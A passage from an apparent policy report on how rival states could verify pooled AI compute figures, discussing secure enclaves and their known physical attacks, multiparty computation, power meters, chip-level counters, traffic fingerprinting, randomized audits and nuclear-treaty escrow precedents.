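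Buyers may not know about the exclusion. Goodin lists six organisations whose descriptions of enclaves are confusing or wrong about it, and says he counted more than a dozen others. Even Nvidia has claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

### Why a cloud customer may accept this and a treaty may not

The makers' position is defensible for an ordinary cloud service. A bank that rents an enclave from a large cloud company mostly fears hackers, other customers and perhaps a corrupt administrator. The cloud company guards its buildings, vets its technicians and would lose far more business by attacking a customer's machine than it could gain from one bank's data. Asad and colleagues describe a compromise in which the customer trusts the company to guard the hardware but not to operate the software.

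In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) sees the purpose of enclaves as separating three roles: running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. He objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. His objection is stronger for a compute group than for a bank, because the roles could overlap. If A hosts the enclave, A runs the chip and wants to know the others' data. If A is also home to the company that makes the chip, it may influence all three roles.

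A state that hosts the enclave is well placed to attack it. Its technicians can bring in equipment and open the server without being questioned, and they don't have to finish in three minutes. They can practise on identical machines until the attack works reliably. The DDRop team has published its board designs and software, so even a small state could start from those.

De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways for an attacker to get physical access without owning the machine: through insiders, tampering with parts before delivery, and legal compulsion. A government can use all three. Large cloud companies have strong defences against the first two, but Goodin considers it unclear whether a valid subpoena could force a cloud company to attack its own enclaves.

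When The Hacker News reported TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. That is somewhat reassuring for companies, because victims of criminal attacks usually complain. It is less reassuring for states that pool compute figures, because a rival that read them would leave the machine running normally and tell nobody.

### Six links to trust

Even with an honest host, an enclave would still depend on a long chain of trust. The table lists each link in that chain for an AMD enclave and the harm it could do to the compute group.

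| Link | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AMD | The chip contains a serious flaw or a hidden way to read the enclave |
| Manufacture | Mainly TSMC | The finished chip differs from the design |
| Root keys | AMD | Somebody uses them to certify a fake processor |
| Firmware | AMD | A signed update leaks the figures |
| Certificate service | AMD | It issues a false certificate or refuses to issue any |
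| Host | Whoever holds the machine | The host attacks the hardware or uses an unpatched flaw |

AMD controls four of the six links. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. They add that researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the attestation secret from the first generation of these chips, which made it possible to forge reports. Separately, Google researchers found a way to load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors, and AMD had to update the processors' low-level code and, on some machines, the firmware.

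The links differ in how easily a government could exploit them unnoticed. A back door in the design would be in every chip of that model, where any researcher might find it, so the maker would be risking its whole business. But an order to sign one false certificate would affect no other customer and might leave no trace outside the company.

The contributors could try to prevent this by recording their chip's identity when they install it and accepting attestations only from that chip. But Sakurai points out that the maker knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret used to derive it. A government that obtained that secret could sign as the group's own chip, so the group would also have to prevent the forger from intercepting its messages.

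If the group freezes the firmware at the version its experts have examined, the enclave stays open to every flaw discovered later. If it accepts updates, each one brings new code from the maker, parts of which are secret. The group could wait a few months before installing each update so that independent researchers have time to examine it, but Fabricked shows the risk of leaving a known flaw unpatched.

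### What rival states could accept

Suspicion of foreign chips already affects policy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for tracking functions in exported chips. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one.

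Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because a search that finds no hidden function may have missed one that was hidden well. The dispute also shows a difficulty for verification, since one government may regard a chip that reports its own location as a useful safeguard while another may regard it as spying.

The Chinese company Hygon, whose early processors came from a licensed AMD design, sells server chips with an enclave feature called CSV, which protects virtual machines in much the same way as AMD's technology. CSV uses Chinese encryption standards, and its certificates lead back to Hygon. The United States put Hygon on its export blacklist in 2019.

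An American official who had to send a secret figure to a Hygon enclave would have the same objections as a Chinese official sending one to an AMD enclave. The American would probably also find less published research on Hygon's weaknesses, but that would not be a reason to trust the chip more. AMD and Intel have a long list of known flaws partly because so many independent researchers study their products.

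Some links could be made acceptable to both sides. The members could guard against a chip compromised specifically to target them by buying a hundred ordinary servers in several countries and choosing one by lot, though this would not help against a back door in every chip. They could also download the necessary certificates in advance, so that sanctions or a trade dispute could not suddenly stop the calculation.

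Root keys and firmware are the hardest parts to trust because the chip maker still controls them after the sale. A rival state has little reason to assume the maker would refuse its own government. The host is easier to deal with because the members can agree on where the machine is kept and who has physical access to it.

### A neutral host or a jointly guarded room

The simplest change is to have an organisation that contributes no figure host the enclave in a country with no large AI industry. This host would have less reason to cheat than A or B. But it would face the same pressures as a neutral server operator in an MPC system, and its failure would do more harm because its machine holds all five figures, not just shares of them.

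Even a neutral host would need competent guards to keep intruders away for as long as the machine is in use, because one short visit is enough to install a device like DDRop. The host would also have to inspect the server before installing it, in case somebody had tampered with it during delivery.

The contributors could guard the machine together instead. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has interfered with equipment between visits. Each of the five contributors could put its own seal on the server and its own camera in the room, and the door could require all five keys. Harack and colleagues have suggested a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which all parties verify a data centre.

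An annual total makes this much easier, because the members would need to guard a server for a day rather than a year. They could choose the server by lot, open it together, and look for anything that should not be there. Their representatives could then stay in the room during the calculation and destroy the machine afterwards.

This would also reduce their dependence on the chip maker. If the computer has no network connection and everyone can see it, a forged attestation from somewhere else is useless. A hidden function in the chip might still read the figures, but it would have difficulty sending them out of the room. The room would need shielding, because radio signals and other unintended emissions could still leak the figures.

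In that setting, an ordinary computer would do almost as well. The enclave would add protection in case someone briefly escaped the others' attention. Joint guarding is less suitable for frequent checks or anomaly models that need new data every week, because the representatives would have to be there each time. Some researchers propose purpose-built verification hardware for this continuous work.

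### Knowing which machine is answering

Contributors that connect to a host over a network cannot learn the machine's location from an ordinary attestation, which identifies the program and shows that the chip is genuine. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

TEE Anchor addresses this by having an organisation vouch for its own machines. Sakurai, who works for a Japanese company that develops enclave software, describes two stages. When the organisation installs a server, it reads the processor's unique identification number from data that the chip maker has signed. It then issues a certificate to confirm that it controls the processor with that number.

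Later, a contributor checks the attestation in the usual way, then compares the identification number behind it with the one in the organisation's certificate. If A answers from a machine in its own basement, the two numbers will differ. They will differ even if A has stolen that machine's attestation key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

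Sakurai argues that the same comparison can also stop redirected connections if the server's certificate ties the attestation to the connection and the certificate's private key stays secret. An attacker would then need physical access to an approved machine. This is an argument from stated assumptions, not an experimental result. All seven methods that Sardar's team examined failed, so a compute group should have independent experts analyse whatever protocol it chooses.

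The scheme offers no protection against the organisation that issues the certificates. If A certifies its own server, the certificate proves that the server belongs to A, which is what worries the others. The scheme also assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before installation. It is therefore useful only if all five can first agree on a host they trust.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but Intel's covers only its own chips and AMD's appears to be for cloud companies. Another possibility is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, where several independent organisations keep a joint register of processors and their verified locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry. Sakurai considers this costly for companies with many servers, but a compute group would need to register only a few. The group should require unanimous approval so that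 B, C and D can't register a machine that A distrusts.

### Open designs

A more ambitious remedy would replace commercial chips with ones whose complete design and firmware are public. Engineers in every member state could then look for back doors and flaws, and no single company would have to approve each update. Open enclave designs already exist for research. One is Keystone, which runs on processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set.

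An open design would not prove that a finished chip matches it. Checking a chip requires specialised microscopes and usually destroys it, so the members would have to examine some chips from a batch and use others. That is more feasible for a simple chip than for a modern server processor with billions of transistors.

A slow chip made with decades-old technology would be enough to add five numbers. Many more countries can make such chips, and inspectors can see their larger features more easily. The group would still have to agree on who creates the root keys and how to protect them. The chip would also get less scrutiny than a widely used product, because few outside researchers would have a copy to attack.

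### Splitting the figures among makers

All of these arrangements still keep every figure on a single machine, which secret sharing can avoid. The private messenger Signal, for example, lets users recover account data with a PIN and uses an enclave to limit the number of guesses so that nobody can try every PIN.

In 2024 Signal presented a version of this service that divides trust among three kinds of enclave, from Intel, AMD and Amazon, in the data centres of three cloud companies. An attacker who breaks only one kind cannot recover a user's secret. Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users by then, and estimated the cost at a quarter of a cent per user per year. The system is good evidence that enclaves from several makers can work together at scale, although it stores and recovers secrets rather than computing statistics.

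All three makers are American. This suits Signal, which wants protection if one technology fails, but a Chinese contributor would worry that one government could pressure all three. A compute group would want makers that answer to different governments and would also have to decide carefully who hosts which chip.

Suppose each figure is split into two shares, one held in enclave X, whose chip comes from A's industry, and the other in enclave Y, whose chip comes from B's industry. To be cautious, assume that a government can break into any enclave whose chip its own industry made, and that a host can break into any enclave it holds.

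| Host of X | Host of Y | Who can read X | Who can read Y | Who can read the figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B | Nobody |
| B | A | A and B | A and B | A or B |
| Neutral host N | The same host N | A and N | B and N | N |
| Neutral host N | Neutral host M | A and N | B and M | Nobody |

Under these assumptions, the worst arrangement is for each rival to host the other's chip. A could get one share through its own chip maker and the other by attacking the machine it hosts, and B could do the same. It is safer for each rival to host its own industry's chip, or for two separate neutral hosts to hold them.

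If A and B run the servers, they could still collude against C, D and E. A third enclave with an independent maker and host would help, but suitable chips are scarce. Arm, a British company, has designed an enclave technology that other manufacturers can build into their processors. Sakurai tested it on a simulated machine because no production hardware was available.

The servers would then compute on the shares with an MPC protocol, as in JOCONDE. TEE.fail and DDRop contradict the JOCONDE designers' view that physical access adds little to an attacker's power. But combining MPC with enclaves remains sound, because an attacker who breaks one enclave has the same power as a malicious server operator. Against such an attacker, SPDZ would keep the figures secret and expose any change to the total, although the attacker could still stop the calculation.

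The enclaves would still make collusion harder, although a forged attestation could hide a changed program. For a yearly total or threshold check, the combination would take only a few seconds longer than a single enclave, but the group would have to manage several machines.

Splitting the figures under MPC limits which software a group can run, whereas an enclave can run almost any. Simple anomaly rules would still work under MPC, but a large language model that reads thousands of pages of purchase contracts would be far too slow. A group that wanted one would have to put the documents in a single enclave and trust the chip maker and the host.

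## Designs for verifying AI compute: whether the reported figures are true

MPC, enclaves and validity proofs would all fail to detect A entering 500 instead of its true 620, because 500 is a possible figure. The group needs authenticated inputs, which are figures that a meter, chip or auditor has signed so that their owner cannot alter them before the calculation.

Researchers have published several designs for verifying AI compute that could supply such figures. The designs are mainly intended for treaties that would restrict AI development, not for pooled statistics, and much of the hardware they require does not exist yet.

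### Where a true figure could come from

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They also produce testimony, such as an engineer revealing that A has hidden a data centre, while a joint calculation needs figures.

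The table lists the main sources of figures and, where possible, uses Ansari's readiness ratings, which grade 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the grades on published research and did not test any devices.

| Source | What it measures | Whom the other contributors must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours sold to each customer | The cloud company | Deployable now |
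| Power meters | Electricity used at a site | Whoever installs and guards the meter | Deployable now for rough estimates |
| Counters on AI chips | Operations performed | The chip maker | Needs research and development |
| Enclaves on AI chips | Which program ran | The chip maker and the host | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processors | Operations, and data entering and leaving a chip | The makers of the added processor and its casing | Needs research and development |
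| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a group of chips | Their own processors, and simple optical parts that everyone can inspect | Design stage |
| Inspectors | Chips present on the day | The inspectors | Deployable now |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Current methods either give rough answers or rely on the inspected organisation's cooperation.

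### Billing records and split training runs

Cloud companies already record what kind of chips each customer rents, for how long, and with what network connections. The cloud company could sign these records, and the customer couldn't change them. The main weakness of this method for a compute group is that billing records don't cover developers that own their data centres. If A's largest cloud company also trains A's largest models, it would be signing the figure for its own compute.

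Billing records are more useful for catching a customer who splits a training run among several providers. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without crossing a reporting limit of 10^25. A chip running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the limit equals about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the developer rents 2.8 million chip-hours from each of three cloud companies, each company sees usage at only 40 per cent of the limit, even though the total of 8.4 million chip-hours exceeds it.

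Ansari calls this "compute structuring", after the trick of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. In one published example, the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could be disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer training methods need much less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and the machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It's unclear whether such methods can scale to the largest models.

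A joint threshold check could reveal the split run. Each cloud company would enter each customer's chip-hours as secret figures. The servers would match customers across companies, add up each one's hours and compare the total with the limit of 6.9 million. They would publish only the names of customers over the limit, so no company would see another's customer list. False entries are less likely than when a state reports on itself, because the companies supplying the figures are not the ones trying to hide the run.

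The developer could respond by renting through three shell companies, so the check needs reliable information about who owns each customer. Ansari rates such identity checks as near-term because they are simple for one provider but hard to coordinate among many.

A flag would not prove that anyone had trained a large model, since a popular chatbot could use 7 million chip-hours just answering questions. Software can tell training from other work by power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 per cent across ten model designs, measured under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers.

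Splitting a run across sites doesn't lower a state's total, provided the total includes every data centre in the state. State A's total is 620 whether its developers use one site or fifty.

### What a power meter can and cannot show

Data centres already have electricity meters, which could sign their readings. Estimating compute from electricity use is harder. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can run about 71,000 chips. If the requirement could be between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the estimate ranges from about 62,000 to 83,000 chips. A contributor could also declare old chips and run new ones, which perform more operations with the same electricity.

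Power readings are therefore better for setting an upper limit on a site's compute than for measuring it. They can expose a contributor that declares 10,000 chips at a site with enough power for 70,000, but they can't reveal a modest training run at a large site. According to Ansari, BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average. A 1 per cent error at a 100-megawatt site could hide six such runs.

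The other contributors must also be sure that the meter measures the building's whole power supply. A could install generators behind the meter or run a second cable to part of the building. The meter would then put a genuine signature on an incomplete reading.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone would be enough to identify what a determined state's chips are doing. They prefer to restrict how the chips are cabled. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside, which is enough to send answers to users but not to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. If a compute group wanted to count only the chips available for large-scale training, it could list these restricted chips separately.

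### Counters and enclaves on AI chips

The most direct way to measure compute would be for every chip to count its own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers intended them for finding faults. Ansari points out that they are accessible through the chip's firmware. An owner that controls the firmware might be able to change the count. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

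An enclave on an AI chip could attest which training program ran there and how many operations it performed. Such enclaves now seem able to cover several chips at once, as any large training run would require, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that they could not yet do so. NVIDIA explains in a thread on its developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that the H100 generation's multi-chip mode leaves the links between chips unencrypted, while the next generation, Blackwell, has special hardware to encrypt them. A user later reported that this was working on systems with eight chips.

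NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin Platform* page says that the company's next platform extends protection to the whole rack, which contains 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so. These claims come from the manufacturer and the trade press, not from independent tests.

Even so, a training run on 10,000 chips would need 139 such racks, and somebody would have to combine their attestations into one figure. The attestations would also miss any work that ran outside the enclaves, unless they had to cover all of every chip's time. The recent attacks on server enclaves also make it risky to rely on a chip that A owns for accurate figures about A.

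A guarantee processor is a small security chip that sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof casing and monitors everything that goes in and out. *Part III* of a series on these devices (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could come to trust one. The states could examine an existing open design, or develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot cooperate that closely, two blocs could each make a processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would then be of little use unless the other had a matching one.

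The states would still have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If a state slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would be tested is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 per cent.

If it altered only ten, the chance would be 1 per cent. A state would need to alter many chips to falsify a large compute total, so this kind of testing is better suited to checking totals than to protecting a single secret. Ansari similarly argues that the casing doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

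Scher and Thiergart think one version of the device could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. That is faster than waiting for a new generation of AI chips, but their estimate does not include the negotiations over whose design to use.

### Recording the traffic instead

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system that records what enters and leaves a data centre and lets each side check the records with its own equipment. The draft does not seek a chip that both sides trust, because Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to prove that a complex chip has no back door.

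*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the recording device. Suppose A owns the data centre and B wants to check it.

1. A gateway sits on every cable between A's chips and the outside world. It calculates hashes of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to B.
2. A glass splitter gives A a copy of everything the gateway sends to B. A calculates the hashes itself to confirm that the gateway is not leaking secrets.
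3. A stores the original data on its own premises.
4. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A must enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its data centre.
5. Computers supplied by A, B and a third party each repeat the declared work and compare their answers. Only a short verdict leaves the room, and only if they agree.

The splitter is two pieces of glass fibre fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A and B also generate random numbers together, which the gateway uses to overwrite parts of each message where A could hide information.

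No one has built a complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. The working draft lists many open questions, such as how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre and how to install the devices securely. The gateway would make it harder to get the results of a secret training run out of the building without leaving a record, but it would not directly detect the run.

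Scher and Thiergart describe how to turn the recordings into a compute figure through compute accounting. A data centre logs what its chips did, inspectors repeat a sample of that work on trusted machines, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are enough for about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP limit.

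Checking reported figures by repeating the work requires a data centre that both sides trust to repeat it without leaking it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues' plan also relies on such a data centre. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

These studies broadly agree on what is missing, but they are not independent. Scher, Aarne and Baker's co-author Miles Brundage all contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for comments. Their shared timetable is the informed opinion of a small field that has so far built very little of the equipment.

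### Getting a signed figure into the calculation

Suppose A has a reliable meter, and it reads 620. The meter cannot publish a signed 620, because that figure is secret. An enclave can check the signature, but in MPC no server may see the figure, and checking a signature on a hidden number takes far more computation than adding the number to the total.

A simpler solution is to have the meter replace A in the input step of the Danish system. If the servers' hidden random number is 4,000, the meter subtracts it from 620 and signs the result, 6,627 modulo 10,007. Every server can check the signature in the ordinary way, because 6,627 reveals nothing without 4,000.

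A carries the messages between the servers and the meter, so it could try to give the meter a false random number. If A gave it 4,120, the meter would sign 6,507, and the servers would end up with a hidden value of 500. To prevent this, the servers must sign their shares of the random number, and the meter must check those signatures.

The same method works with 200 meters at 200 sites, and the servers can add the readings without learning any of them. An auditor could also replace the meter, but the auditor would know A's figure. Five national auditors who each know one figure are less of a risk than a secretariat that knows all five. But A's auditor would have to be independent enough to refuse if A's government asked it to approve a false figure, and B might not believe that it was.

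### Locking in the records, then opening a few

A group that doesn't want to wait for new hardware can send inspectors to count chips. Scher and Thiergart believe inspections could start almost immediately if governments allowed them. Visiting every site would take a lot of work and reveal every chip count, so the group could instead collect secret declarations and audit some sites at random.

Before the joint calculation, each contributor writes a record for each site, stating the site's location and amount of compute, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to every record. Some types of commitment can be added together without being opened, so the servers could confirm that a contributor's records add up to the figure it entered. The group draws a random sample of sites only after this check, and inspectors take the opened records to those sites.

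Suppose A has 200 records, 10 of which are false, and inspectors open 20. The chance that the first record they open is accurate is 190/200. If it is, the chance for the second is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the twenty fractions gives a 34 per cent chance that all the opened records are accurate, so the inspectors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

| Records opened, out of 200 | Chance of finding a false record if 10 are false | If only 1 is false |
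|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 40 | 90% | 20% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

If A made the same false declarations for three years and faced a new random sample each year, the chance of catching it would rise to 96 per cent. When there are very many records, the chance of detecting a given share of false ones depends only on the size of the sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of a data centre's traffic records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the falsification.

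The last column of the table shows that a cheat does best by putting the whole lie into one record. A could hide 120 units by understating its largest site and would have a 90 per cent chance of passing an audit of 20 records. Auditors who check records with large declared figures more often, as they often do when records are uneven, would tend to miss this site because A has made it look small. That method works when somebody exaggerates. The group should base the sample on something A doesn't control, such as the capacity of each site's power connection as seen in satellite images. That would require A to reveal, or others to know, roughly where its sites are.

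The audit can deter cheating without catching every lie. Cankaya applies a model in which a state cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. With a 66 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 1.5 times the gain. A state that expects a decisive military advantage might still take the risk, and so might one that doubts the others would punish it.

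The group also needs to agree on how to handle a mismatch, which may be an honest mistake. Cankaya warns that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if members treat every fault as a violation, but that a cheat will always blame the equipment if they excuse every fault. The draft therefore calls for a fixed series of steps, from further questions to a full investigation, that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

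Every audit reveals some sites to the inspectors. If they open a tenth of the records each year, they will have seen about 65 per cent of A's sites after ten years. Contributors that fear sabotage may insist on small samples, or on inspectors from countries with no reason to attack them.

### A nuclear precedent on paper

Arms-control researchers have worked on almost the same problem. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for North Korea to declare all of its nuclear sites without immediately giving the United States a list of targets. North Korea would commit to a complete declaration at the start, then reveal one site at a time as negotiations progressed.

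Their method divides a map of the country into 151,200 points, about a mile apart. Every point gets a commitment, whether or not there is a site there. North Korea would have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, but outsiders could not tell those points from the empty ones. Each pair of commitments is then hashed to produce one new value. Those values are paired and hashed in turn, and after 18 levels a single value remains, short enough for North Korea to bring to the negotiations on a piece of paper.

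To reveal one site, North Korea would publish that site's record and the 18 neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. Anyone could repeat the hashing and check that it led to the original value, because a false record would lead to a different one. The other points would stay hidden.

The commitments for empty points make the scheme useful against undeclared sites. If American satellites spotted suspicious activity, the United States would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the commitment for that point. Inspectors could visit later if the record listed a site, but if the record was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection immediately and could not claim afterwards that it had always intended to declare the site.

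A compute group could copy this almost unchanged. A would commit to every point on its map and enter the sum of the hidden records in the joint calculation. If B suspected that a new building was a data centre, it could ask A to open that point. Philippe and colleagues also divide each record into layers, so A could first confirm that a site exists and reveal the number of chips only before an inspection. If each year's signed commitment included a hash of the previous one, A could not change earlier records without being detected.

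Rivals may also distrust each other's cryptography. Philippe and colleagues suggest having each side choose a hash function, then combining the two so that the result is secure if either one is.

B could keep naming coordinates until it had mapped all of A's sites, so the group would have to ration such requests. A data centre is easier to disguise than the paper's example suggests, because it can look like a warehouse from above or be hidden inside a building with other legitimate uses.

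Related proposals cover other parts of the problem. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) looks at confirming upper limits on warhead numbers, a problem similar to verifying a cap on compute. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds proofs that a hidden inventory complies with a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how one state could voluntarily limit its deployed missiles and prove it by showing that randomly selected silos are empty. It suggests using public random numbers so that nobody can accuse the state of choosing the silos itself. A compute audit could select its sites the same way.

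### Whether a total is worth having

Cankaya's draft argues that figures such as a model's total training FLOP, or the share of computing spent on training, would not stop a state from secretly developing or using AI. Its examples of rules that countries might want include approving every AI system before use and banning certain uses. Totals are almost useless for checking whether a state follows such rules, because A could truthfully report its 620 units and still use them all for a forbidden project.

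Small projects would also fall within the margin of error. If a total of 1,000 is accurate to within 5 per cent, up to 50 units could be missing, which is more than E owns. For these reasons Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every run of a model. MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart states the institute's view that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Anyone who believes this will want evidence detailed enough to reveal very small violations.

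The objection is persuasive for rules about what states do with their chips. It is weaker if the agreement limits the amount of compute, because then the total is what members need to know. Totals are also useful without a ban.

One use is forecasting. If the annual totals were 1,000, 1,500 and 2,250, members could see that compute was growing by half each year and, at that rate, would pass 5,000 in about two more years. This works even with some dishonesty. If every contributor understated its figure by a fifth every year, the totals would be too low but the growth rate would be right. A sudden change in how much they understated would be more misleading.

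An annual total can also help build confidence. Rivals that have never exchanged compute figures are unlikely to begin by letting each other record all their data-centre traffic. An annual total would give them a reason to agree on units, approve software together and resolve honest mistakes while little is at stake. But a false total could do harm if it reassured members who would otherwise have been more careful. The group would be wise to treat the total as a sum of unverified claims until it has some form of audit.

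The group can also use a total to trigger closer checks without accusing anyone. It could agree that if the sum passes 900, inspectors will open 40 of each contributor's records instead of 20. The threshold check would affect only how many records inspectors open, so a wrong result would cause unnecessary inspections or delay needed ones, but would not by itself lead to sanctions.

The sum still leaves out any site a contributor has not declared. Better meters cannot fix this, because verifiers cannot meter a site they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, since the supply chain is narrow and a secret data centre may be hard to find.

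Chip records would at least allow the group to check the total. Suppose the chip makers' secret sales figures imply that the five contributors together own 1,200 units, but they declared only 1,000. The calculation could output the gap of 200 without revealing anyone's figure. The members would know that chips were missing, but not who had them, and could start looking. Like any check against sales records, this one would miss smuggled chips and those that A had made at home.
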